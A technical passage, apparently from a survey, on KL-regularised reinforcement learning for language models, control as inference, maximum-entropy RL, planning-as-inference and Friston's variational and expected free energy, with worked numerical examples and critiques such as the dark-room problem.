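|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
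| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With λ = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college science questions, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. The correct gradient thus helped both models on both kinds of task, but Qwen gained more on science and Llama more on mathematics. These test scores don't measure how close either model came to the Gibbs distribution.

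Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with λ = 0.001 and found little difference between using the correct gradient and putting K3 in the loss. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were almost equal. When they instead trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it, using the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but putting K3 in the loss made little progress.

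A KL penalty can be useful even when its gradient is biased. Large training runs often save time by learning from answers generated by slightly older versions of the model, which biases the gradient in all four combinations. Shah and colleagues found that such runs could become unstable without a KL term, and that adding either of the two stable combinations steadied them.

The rest of the training procedure is also approximate. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that practical algorithms optimise surrogates for the functional and need not reach its optimum. A more direct method is to sample answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(R/λ) and train the model to imitate the weighted sample. Fan shows that this minimises the forward KL from the Gibbs distribution to the model. However, the model can learn only from answers that appear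 in the sample, and a correct answer with probability 0.001 is missing from about nine in ten batches of 100.

### Functionals that aim at variety

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. If a model gives one correct answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and each has a reward of 1, their scaled rewards are 1.25 and 5. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

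The method works because training treats the divisor, p(y), as a constant, which makes the update the gradient of Σ R(y)·log p(y). Maximising this sum minimises the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. The expected scaled reward cannot be the objective, because it equals the sum of all the rewards under every policy.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid whose reward has several equal peaks. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four peaks, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Scaling recovered all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell by only about 30 per cent.

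A reward-proportional target can also give most of the probability to low-reward answers when there are many of them, which the Gibbs distribution avoids at low λ. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have rewards of 0.01, the best answer gets only 9 per cent of the probability. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers count as the same, which is easy for positions on a grid but harder for essays.

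Other proposals use the reference model differently. Li and colleagues use the forward KL, or a related divergence, with samples from the initial model, so that the model keeps training on the range of answers it could already give. They report that this improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k on mathematics and database queries. *SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution to encourage underrepresented lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain. *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers and trains the model towards it with an approximate forward KL. The paper attributes collapse to the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on one peak. This explanation can't hold for the exact optimum when rewards are equal, but it may hold during training.

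## Control as inference: conditioning on success

Suppose an agent follows its default behaviour and we learn that it succeeded. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each thing it might have done. These probabilities form the same Gibbs distribution that developers aim for when they train a language model with a KL penalty. In control as inference, an agent assumes that it will succeed, works out what it would probably have done in that case, and acts on those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this construction, which lets engineers apply general inference algorithms to planning.

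### Success variables

The model starts with the default probability of each action and the probability of each next state. At every step Levine adds a variable O, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/λ)

where r is the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures this, and in a task with a fixed number of steps it doesn't affect the resulting policy.

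Conditioning on success at every step multiplies the default probability of a trajectory by one such factor per step, so

p(trajectory | success) ∝ p(trajectory)·exp(R/λ)

where R is the total reward. This is the Gibbs distribution of KL control. The policy is the posterior probability of each action, given the current state and success from then on. To find it, Levine works backwards from the last step, calculating the probability of success from each state. This is the same recursion as the one for Todorov's z.

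If each action has only one possible result, as when a language model generates text without using tools, conditioning can change only the agent's actions.

### Optimistic inference

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with reward 1 or a gamble that gives reward 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The two actions have equal default probabilities, and λ = 1. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.3.

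Subtracting the top reward of 3 from each reward gives the safe action a success probability of e⁻² = 0.135. A win succeeds with certainty and a loss with probability e⁻³ = 0.050, so the gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.050 = 0.145. The gamble's posterior probability is therefore 0.145/(0.145 + 0.135) = 0.517.

This mistake happens because conditioning on success changes the odds of winning as well as the choice of action. Given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the posterior probability of a win is 0.69 instead of 0.1. The average reward under the posterior is 1.55, but an agent that adopts the posterior's action probabilities earns 0.64 on average. No policy can produce the posterior, just as the delivery robot at the fork could not make the door open.

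The size of a loss hardly matters. If losing gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the agent would still choose the gamble with probability 0.425. Lowering the temperature normally brings behaviour closer to maximising reward, but it does not help here. At λ = 0.5, the agent chooses the original gamble with probability 0.85.

The mistake also appears in the recursion for values. With V and Q now measuring reward instead of cost, conditioning on success gives

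Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ log Σ p(s′|s, a)·exp(V(s′)/λ)

where the ordinary Bellman equation has the plain average of V(s′). One very good next state can dominate the exponential sum, however bad and likely the others are. Levine explains this as the agent assuming partial control over its environment. The literature calls it optimistic inference.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

To remove the error, we split the KL divergence between trajectory distributions into a part for actions and a part for chance:

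KL(q‖p) = Σ E_q[KL(q(a|s)‖p(a|s)) + KL(q(s′|s, a)‖p(s′|s, a))]

where the sum runs over steps and the initial state is fixed. The second term is the price of changing the odds. Conditioning on success sets this price at λ, so an agent "buys" better odds whenever the extra reward is worth it. Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed by requiring q(s′|s, a) = p(s′|s, a). The second term is then zero, and only the policy π can vary.

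With N equally likely default actions, the remaining divergence is log N minus the entropy H of the policy. Dropping the constant, the agent maximises

E_π[Σ r(s, a) + λ·H(π(·|s))]

This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably as well as for earning reward.

We can solve it backwards, one state at a time. Once the later values are known, the agent has to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

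Σ π(a|s)·[Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)]

The minimum in closed form from KL control, with its sign reversed, gives the answer:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation. Like the standard Bellman equation, it averages over next states, but it replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function that approaches the maximum as λ falls. The third line is the softmax policy, in which the odds of two actions depend on the difference between their Q values.

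In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0.3 for the gamble. The safe action now has probability e/(e + e^0.3) = 0.668, and the average reward rises to 0.77. Lowering the temperature λ to 0.5 raises the safe action's probability to 0.80, so a lower temperature now increases the average reward.

Levine shows that this is still inference, specifically variational inference. It finds the distribution closest to the posterior among those that some policy can produce. In the example, that distribution has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the posterior, because the real odds of winning can't change.

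The method requires little change to existing algorithms. A policy gradient program, for example, only needs to subtract λ log π(a|s) from the reward at each step. Discounting can be included by giving the task a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. When the length of a task can vary, an agent may gain by prolonging it, because an entropy bonus is never negative. Replacing the bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from uniform behaviour removes this incentive.

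### The planning correction

Fixing the dynamics removes the agent's optimism about chance, but a softmax policy still chooses the inferior gamble a third of the time. The remaining problem appears in a choice among ten boxes, where the agent knows which box contains 3 and that the rest are empty. It can take the 3, but if its default is to open a box at random, conditioning on success gives the ten boxes the same value as the gamble, log(0.1e³ + 0.9) = 1.07, because Bayes' rule applies in the same way to an agent's choices and to events outside its control.

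Rosas and colleagues cover both cases with one recursion that gives actions and chance separate temperatures, as Ortega and Braun do. Write

S_λ[X] = λ log E[exp(X/λ)]

for a soft average, which approaches the highest possible value of X as λ goes to zero and the plain average as λ goes to infinity. Without discounting, the recursion is

V(s) = S_λa[r(s, a) + S_λs[V(s′)]]

where the outer average is over default actions and the inner one over next states. The table uses this recursion to compare the two options.

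| Method | λa (actions) | λs (chance) | Value of the gamble | Value of the ten boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | 1 | ∞ | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Planning correction alone | 0 | 1 | 1.07 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary expected reward | 0 | ∞ | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The planning correction comes from Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?* They noticed that researchers had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and showed that all of them maximise

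E_q[Σ (log p(s′|s, a) + r(s, a)/λ)] + entropy term

over distributions q of trajectories. Only the entropy term differs.

| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term per step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Probabilities summed over all trajectories | H(s′, a given s) |
| Planning | The best policy | H(s′ given s, a) |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | H(s′, a given s) − H(a) |
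| MAP | The single most probable trajectory | 0 |

Marginal inference with equal default probabilities is the same as conditioning on success. To derive the planning row, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues start with the policy π that maximises the average of exp(R/λ). Writing the logarithm of this average as a maximum over q introduces the term E_q[log π(a|s)] alongside the full entropy of q. For a given q, the best π is q(a|s), which makes that term equal to −H(a|s). This cancels the part of the entropy that comes from actions and leaves only the part from next states.

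The planning correction therefore adds λ times the entropy of actions given states to the functional that the agent minimises. This cancels the bonus for random behaviour, so the agent always takes the best action. Adding only part of the correction gives a policy between the uncorrected and fully corrected ones, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues connect with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

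On its own, the correction doesn't remove optimism about chance. Nuijten and colleagues present it as the solution to optimistic inference because it penalises plans that depend on lucky outcomes. In the gamble example at λ = 1, it makes the problem worse by raising the probability of the gamble from 0.517 to 1, because 1.07 exceeds the safe reward of 1. To recover ordinary planning, one must also hold the dynamics fixed or put an infinite penalty on changing them. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues impose the infinite penalty by taking a limit, which they write as λ → 0 because their λ multiplies the reward. In this limit, their problem becomes the linear programme over occupancies from optimal control.

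### Which environments separate the methods

When each action has only one possible result, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all find the same best plan. When results are random, they can choose different plans. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a known state, while a second always gives a reward of 2 but leads to any of ten states with equal probability. MAP compares single trajectories. At λ = 1, each trajectory through the second action has a weight of 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, while the trajectory through the first has a weight of e ≈ 2.72, so MAP selects the first action despite its lower reward.

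Marginal MAP avoids this mistake by adding up the ten trajectories, but it fixes the actions in advance. If a robot will see which of two doors is open before choosing, a policy can always pick the open one, while a fixed sequence of moves picks the wrong one half the time. Finding the best fixed sequence is also computationally harder in general than finding the best policy, even in an ordinary Markov decision process.

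Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the methods on problems whose state consists of many variables, each depending on only a few others. Their algorithm, value belief propagation, passes messages between related variables instead of using a table of all the states. One backward and one forward pass of messages solve an ordinary Markov decision process exactly, but in these larger problems the answer is approximate and the algorithm may not converge.

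The first test used 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end, varying the randomness of the dynamics and calculating the exact answers for comparison. When outcomes were highly random, value belief propagation chose better actions than even exact versions of the other methods. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the approximation error in value belief propagation outweighed the advantage of using the right objective.

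In another environment, the agent could give up reward to reduce its need to react to events. Value belief propagation kept reacting and earned a reward of 1. A marginal-MAP planner earned 0.33 because it gave up reward to make its environment easier to handle with a fixed plan, even though it replanned as it went.

The experiments also covered six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. Four domains scored below 0.05 on a scale of randomness from 0 to 1, and in those the new method was competitive with the best existing planners. It had a clear advantage over the leading marginal-MAP planner in the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, which scored 0.18 and 0.23. All six were less random than the synthetic problems in which the method did best.

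These experiments support the claims about averaging over outcomes and reacting to them, but they don't test optimism about gambles. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy that maximises the average of exp(R/λ) also maximises the probability of success, so optimism can't change which policy is best. In the competition problems, the researchers set their parameter close to the limit where optimism disappears.

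Computation may be a greater obstacle in practice. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, object to using the number of variables to measure how much computation such methods need. The calculation needs a joint distribution over each state, action and next state, and the time required grows with the square of the number of states.

### Randomness without uncertainty

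Levine lists exploration among the benefits of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, since an agent that varies its actions may discover better ones. Critics object that this randomness is unrelated to the agent's uncertainty. The agent facing the gamble knows the odds and rewards exactly, yet it gambles a third of the time and would keep doing so as long as λ stayed the same.

Suppose instead that one lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives either always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so a softmax policy pulls each half the time. Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploration, draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action in that world. It also pulls each lever half the time at first, but one pull of the unknown lever reveals its reward. If that reward is 1, Thompson sampling chooses the lever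 every time from then on, whereas the softmax policy at λ = 1 chooses it only 62 per cent of the time.

The difference matters more when an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it sees any reward. If there are twenty moves with two options each, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the agent first succeeds, all its actions look equally good, so the entropy bonus keeps it acting at random.

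Tarbouriech and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, trace the problem to the definition of success. The success variable should indicate whether the optimal policy would take an action, so an agent that knows the safe action is better should give it a probability of 1. Setting the probability of success proportional to exp(reward) instead gives it a probability of 0.483, or 0.668 with fixed dynamics. They argue that the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor, and that algorithms such as soft Q-learning, which is based on the soft Bellman equation, can therefore do badly in simple tasks that need sustained exploration.

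In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that the standard construction can fail on very basic problems. They find that a small modification turns it into an algorithm called K-learning, which they relate to Thompson sampling. According to Nuijten and colleagues, both groups still use inference, but they have the agent infer the value function itself, so that its exploration reflects uncertainty about how good its actions are.

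The objection is weaker when the agent already knows the rewards and transition probabilities, as Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues assume, because such an agent has nothing to explore. An agent that is still learning could in principle treat its own beliefs as part of the state. Ordinary planning would then value information correctly, since pulling the unknown lever leads to a state in which the agent knows which lever is better. But there are usually far too many possible beliefs for an exact solution, and active inference instead adds terms for information to the functional.

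## Variational free energy: one functional for perception and action

An agent that doesn't know its situation exactly has to work out what is happening as well as what to do. Engineers often separate these tasks by estimating the state first and then applying a control rule. Active inference uses one functional, variational free energy, for both. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used this functional to train neural networks in the 1990s. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later built a theory of the brain on it, and has since extended the theory to living things in general.

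### Two ways to split the functional

The agent has a generative model p(s, o), the joint probability of hidden states s and observations o. It also has a belief q(s), a distribution over the hidden states. After an observation o, the variational free energy of the belief is

F[q, o] = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s, o)]

Writing the joint probability as p(s|o)·p(o) gives

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log p(o)

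The last term is the surprisal of the observation, which doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, so F is never below the surprisal and equals it only when the belief is the exact posterior. Writing the joint probability as p(o|s)·p(s) instead gives

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s)) − E_q[log p(o|s)]

Here the KL term, known as complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior p(s). The other term is the negative of accuracy, which is the log-probability of the observation, averaged over the belief.

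*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes the split into divergence and surprisal as useful for understanding free energy but not for minimising it, because the agent doesn't know the posterior. The split into complexity and accuracy requires only the prior and the likelihood p(o|s), which the generative model contains, so the agent can approach the posterior without knowing it in advance.

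Complexity minus accuracy is also the functional of KL control with λ = 1, with the prior in place of the default behaviour and −log p(o|s) in place of the cost. The Gibbs distribution that minimises it is p(s)·p(o|s)/p(o), the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

### Perception

Suppose the delivery robot works in a building where the door is open half the time. Its draught sensor fires with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is shut. Under the model, the probability that the sensor fires is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the surprisal when it fires is −ln 0.55 = 0.598.

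| Belief that the door is open | Complexity | Negative accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 0.818 (the exact posterior) | 0.219 | 0.379 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.256 | 0.624 | 0.026 |

Keeping the prior as the belief adds no complexity but fits the reading poorly. A belief of 0.9 fits the reading better than the posterior does, but the extra complexity outweighs the improvement in fit.

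The robot could apply Bayes' rule directly with two hidden states, but thirty doors would have over a billion combinations of open and shut. If the robot treats the doors as independent, its belief needs only thirty numbers, which it can adjust to lower the free energy. The result is approximate because the doors may be correlated in the true posterior.

However good the belief, perception can't bring the free energy below 0.598. To go lower, the robot would need a less surprising reading.

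### Action

*The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why Friston extends the minimisation to action. A fish that spends long out of water dies, so living fish are nearly always in water. An organism therefore has to avoid sensations that are improbable for its kind. It can't calculate the surprisal of those sensations directly, so it lowers the free energy, which is an upper bound on surprisal.

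Suppose an animal's generative model gives its body temperature s a Gaussian distribution with mean 37 °C and variance 1. The model also gives the reading o from its temperature sensors a Gaussian distribution with mean s and variance 1. The body is at 36 °C and the sensors register this correctly. If m is the mean of the animal's belief about its temperature, then apart from constants

F = ½(o − m)² + ½(m − 37)²

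The belief settles halfway, at 36.5, where F is 0.25. If the animal then shivers until its temperature reaches 37, the reading and the belief both reach 37 and F falls to 0. Buckley and colleagues point out that expectations like this one in effect encode the organism's desires.

The variances determine how much the animal changes its belief and how strongly it acts. Researchers usually work with precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the reading has variance σₒ² and the expectation has variance σₛ², the free energy after the belief has settled is

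F = (37 − o)² / (2(σₒ² + σₛ²))

It falls by (37 − o)/(σₒ² + σₛ²) per degree as the body warms. In this example, the animal heats itself at this rate in degrees per hour, while a cold room cools it towards 36 at o − 36 degrees per hour.

| Variance of expectation | Variance of reading | Belief at 36 °C | Initial heating rate | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 36.09 |
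| 1 | 1 | 36.5 | 0.5 | 36.33 |
| 1/9 | 1 | 36.9 | 0.9 | 36.47 |
| 1 | 9 | 36.9 | 0.1 | 36.09 |

With an imprecise expectation, the belief moves away from 37 °C and the body barely warms. A precise expectation keeps the belief close to 37 °C, and the body warms more. The animal in the bottom row also believes that it is at 36.9 °C, but only because it gives its sensors little weight, so it hardly acts. Without the heat loss, all four animals would eventually reach 37 °C, at different speeds.

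This rule lowers only the free energy of the present reading. An animal following it would not cross a colder room to reach a fire, because the first steps would raise its free energy. Choosing that route requires a score for future observations, which the next section covers.

### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) applies the same idea to muscles. It proposes that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the arm's own sensors will report. In the usual account of motor control, the brain instead works out which commands will move the arm and sends those.

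To bend the elbow, for example, the motor cortex predicts the signals that length sensors in the biceps would send if the muscle were shorter. Circuits in the spinal cord compare this prediction with the actual signals. The mismatch excites the neurons that contract the muscle, and the contraction removes the mismatch. The knee-jerk reflex works similarly, except that a tap on the tendon creates the mismatch by stretching the muscle.

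*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* derives this from the free energy. Action can lower F only by changing what the senses report, so the rule for action contains only the sensory prediction error and the effect of the action on the senses. *The Anatomy of Inference* notes that the brain could also remove the error by changing the prediction. For the arm to move, the prediction therefore has to be precise enough that evidence that the arm has not moved doesn't overturn it.

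Adams and colleagues tested the proposal against anatomy. In the visual system, nerve fibres that carry signals up to higher areas drive their targets strongly and end in small, separate clusters. The fibres that run back down branch widely and mostly adjust the activity of their targets. The motor cortex's descending fibres should resemble the descending visual fibres if they carry predictions, and the ascending ones if they carry commands. They matched the prediction account in how widely they branch, how they affect their targets and which receptors they act on. The main exception was that fibres descending between motor areas start mostly in the upper layers of the cortex, as ascending visual fibres do.

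This evidence could have contradicted the theory, but it is weaker than a new prediction because researchers already knew of the resemblance and the paper was written to explain it. It is also more relevant to commands than to costs, because optimal control specifies a policy, not the nerve fibres that carry it out. A policy that minimises a cost could work by adjusting reflexes.

Experiments with electrical stimulation have a similar limitation. Stimulating one point in a monkey's motor cortex for half a second moved its arm to the same place wherever the arm started. Adams and colleagues take this as a sign that the cortex specifies the result of a movement, although they acknowledge that the method is controversial because such stimulation is unnatural. An older theory, threshold control, explains the same result without predictions, by proposing that descending signals set the muscle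 length at which reflexes begin to act.

### Does the prior replace the cost?

Adams and colleagues write that prior beliefs about desired trajectories replace cost functions. One reply is that these beliefs function as costs. As in control as inference, one can turn almost any cost functional C into probabilities, here a prior over trajectories proportional to exp(−C). The surprisal of a trajectory is then C plus a constant. Conversely, the negative logarithm of any prior can serve as a cost. In the temperature example, the settled free energy is a quadratic penalty for deviating from 37 °C.

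Friston accepts the correspondence. His 2010 review, *The free-energy principle*, describes surprise as the complement of value, or expected reward. The disagreement is therefore about which description explains more.

For reaching movements, a cost can explain more than a prior. Minimising jerk, for example, yields the bell-shaped speed profile of a reach, whereas a prior that gives high probability to reaches with this profile assumes it. Adams and colleagues suggest that some priors are innate and that most develop through learning, but they do not discuss the details. If researchers showed how an infant's experience produces the prior, active inference would explain something that the minimum-jerk cost takes as given.

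Predictions may not remove the computational problem either. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand on the same cup, so the brain still has to choose one set of predicted muscle signals. *Embodied skillful performance* makes the related criticism that replacing commands with predictions only appears to solve the hardest part of working backwards from a goal to the muscles.

Active inference differs from standard optimal control in how the target affects belief. A controller that separates estimation from control does not use its target to estimate the state. In active inference, the target can enter the generative model as a prior, which biases perception. The animal in the example therefore believes it is at 36.5 °C when its sensors register 36 °C.

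### The dark room

Critics of Friston's theory have objected that an agent acting to lower surprisal could stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens, yet animals don't do this. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, debate the objection as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

Friston answers that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. Suppose an agent senses either light or dark, and its model gives light a probability of 2/3. In the dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprisal of −ln(1/3) = 1.10 under the model. Outdoors, where it is light two-thirds of the time, the average surprisal is 0.64, so the agent should leave. An animal adapted to caves would have a different model and should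 stay.

This answers the original objection, but the agent in the example still has no reason to live outdoors. In a room with the light always on, its surprisal would be only −ln(2/3) = 0.41. Average surprisal is linear in how often each sensation occurs, just as expected cost is linear in occupancy, so the agent does best by having its most probable sensation all the time. Variety is better only if the model makes change probable. If it gave a probability of 0.9 to the light switching each hour, staying in either room would have a surprisal of 2.30 per hour. Friston holds that models must include wandering from one state to another, but this builds into the model the restlessness that the theory was supposed to explain.

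Hunger does not easily explain why an agent would leave a dark room. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) cites the philosopher Colin Klein's reply that hunger there is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the agent dies. Hunger is surprising only if the agent expects to be fed, and the agent could then remove the error by revising that expectation instead of looking for food. In the temperature example, an animal that could change its expected temperature to 36 would reach zero free energy without warming up.

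Goals must therefore resist revision, but they can't be completely fixed, because people fast for religious reasons and go on hunger strike. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that precision determines how strongly a goal resists revision. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through repetition or from parents and peers, and neither kind always outranks the other. A hunger striker's political commitment can therefore outweigh the expectation of eating. This is consistent with the mathematics, but precision now has the role that strength of desire has in everyday explanations, and it needs to be measured independently.

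Their reply describes agents as optimists who predict good outcomes and act to bring them about. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends Friston's original answer but objects to calling agents optimists. There is nothing optimistic about seeking out a dark room, but an agent whose model expects darkness would do so for the same reason that other agents leave one.

### Is anything left to test?

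Sun and Firestone argue that explanations of behaviour by an agent's predictions about itself are either false or trivial. They are false if they mean that people literally predict how long they will linger in rooms. They are trivial if any behaviour counts as evidence of a matching prediction, in which case people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement in this sense could explain anything.

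Thornton makes the same point with four imaginary camera robots at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise, but each has a different model of its images. When a patch of pink appears, the first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second, whose model predicts blobs of colour, does nothing. The third, whose model predicts texture, wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees.

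Friston replies that natural selection narrows the choice of model, because only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that many species live in the same wood, each adapted to it in its own way. Friston's reply implies a test, since he expects animals with higher average surprise to be less fit, but the test would require measuring everything the animals sense.

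Friston also concedes that minimising surprise is a tautology, since agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently. He places the theory's content in the free energy bound, which he says implies that adaptive agents must infer the causes of their sensations. The temperature example counts against this, because once the belief has settled, the heating rate is (37 − o)/(σₒ² + σₛ²), and a thermostat with no beliefs could follow the same rule. Low free energy in an animal's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the animal performs inference.

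*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the more general point that variational free energy is only a mathematical construct, so the biological content has to come from elsewhere, in practice from a particular generative model. Researchers can test that model if they specify it in advance.

The bias in perception offers a way to do this, because the same expectation affects both belief and action. Suppose a person follows the temperature model, their sensors have a known variance of 1, and they judge a temperature of 36 °C to be 36.5 °C. The variance of their expectation must then be 1. If training makes the expectation more precise, so that they judge the same temperature to be 36.9 °C, the variance must be 1/9, and their effort to warm up should become 1.8 times as strong. A theory with separate estimates and costs doesn't require the two changes to occur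 together. If the effort stays the same, this generative model is wrong, although a defender of free energy minimisation could propose another.

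## Expected free energy: choosing plans that also gather information

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that the agent already has. It can't rank plans by their results, because the agent hasn't observed those results yet. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write out the free energy of a whole sequence of states, past and future. The terms that measure fit to observations cover only the past and present. The terms for future states measure only how far the agent's predictions depart from its own model of how actions change the world, and with exact beliefs that departure is zero for every plan. For the cold animal in the previous section, crossing a colder room to reach a fire would then score the same as staying put.

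Active inference therefore uses a second functional, expected free energy, which averages over the observations a plan would probably produce. A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions, which papers on active inference often call a policy.

### Two forms of the same score

Let q(s|u) be the agent's prediction of the hidden states under plan u, and q(o|u) its prediction of the observations. The preference prior p̂(o) gives high probability to observations that the agent wants. The expected free energy is

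G(u) = E[log q(s|u) − log q(s|o, u) − log p̂(o)]

where the average is over the predicted states and observations, and q(s|o, u) is the belief that the agent would hold after observing o. Grouping the first two terms gives

G(u) = −E[log p̂(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o, u)‖q(s|u))]

The first term is the negative preference value. The second is minus the information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its belief.

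By Bayes' rule, q(s|o, u)/q(s|u) equals p(o|s)/q(o|u). Substituting this into the definition gives the other form:

G(u) = KL(q(o|u)‖p̂(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

The first term, called risk, is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation once the state is known.

The two forms agree if the preferences concern observations and the future belief is the exact posterior. With an approximate posterior, the first form underestimates how much information the plan would gather. Many papers instead define preferences over states and use KL(q(s|u)‖p̂(s)) as the risk. If p̂(o) is the distribution of observations that p̂(s) implies, this version of G is higher by the average divergence between the agent's future belief and the belief it would reach from the same observation if it started from p̂(s). This difference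 can vary between plans, so the two versions can rank plans differently.

### Three lamps

Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to a door being open or shut, and it can look at one of three lamps. The working lamp is green if the door is open and red if it is shut. The random lamp turns green or red by chance. The stuck lamp is always green. The preference prior gives each colour a probability of one half.

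| Lamp | Risk | Ambiguity | Negative preference value | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Stuck | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The working lamp has a lower expected free energy than the other two, by ln 2 = 0.693. The random lamp's is higher because of ambiguity, and the stuck lamp's is higher because of risk, since it never shows red and the preference prior gives red a probability of one half. An agent rewarded only by log p̂(o) would be indifferent among the three.

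The random lamp's colours must be twice as probable under the preference prior as the working lamp's for the two lamps to tie. Suppose the random lamp shows blue or yellow, with preferred probabilities of 1/3 each, while the working lamp's green and red have 1/6 each. The working lamp then scores ln 6 − ln 2 = 1.10, and the random lamp scores ln 3 = 1.10.

### Does it follow from free energy?

Active inference turns these scores into behaviour by giving each plan a prior probability proportional to exp(−G). In the table, the working lamp gets a probability of one half and each of the others gets one quarter. Torresan and colleagues describe this choice of prior as a key step in the theory. The choice is an extra assumption, and its justification is disputed.

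In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that expected free energy is not simply the free energy of the future, and that the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations discourages exploration. The complexity term in that extension, averaged over the predicted observations, equals the information gain. The extension therefore penalises information gain, whereas expected free energy rewards it.

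In the lamp example, averaging the ordinary variational free energy over the robot's own predictions gives 0.693 for both the working and random lamps, and 0 for the stuck lamp. A robot that minimised this average would look at the stuck lamp, much like the agent that stays in the dark room.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) relates the many proposed objectives for exploration by distinguishing "evidence" objectives from "divergence" objectives. In the example, all three lamps tie under the evidence objective, which maximises the expected log-probability of preferred observations. The divergence objective, which minimises the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, rules out the stuck lamp. Only the ambiguity term rules out the random lamp.

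### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep the variational free energy and change the model. Their model includes θ, a set of unknown facts that stay fixed, such as the layout of a maze. They multiply it by a preference prior over states and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

- exp(H(s|u)) favours plans that leave many future states possible.
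- exp(−H(o|s, θ)), with the entropy averaged over θ, favours states with predictable observations.
- exp(KL(q(θ|o, s)‖q(θ|s))) favours observations that change the belief about θ.

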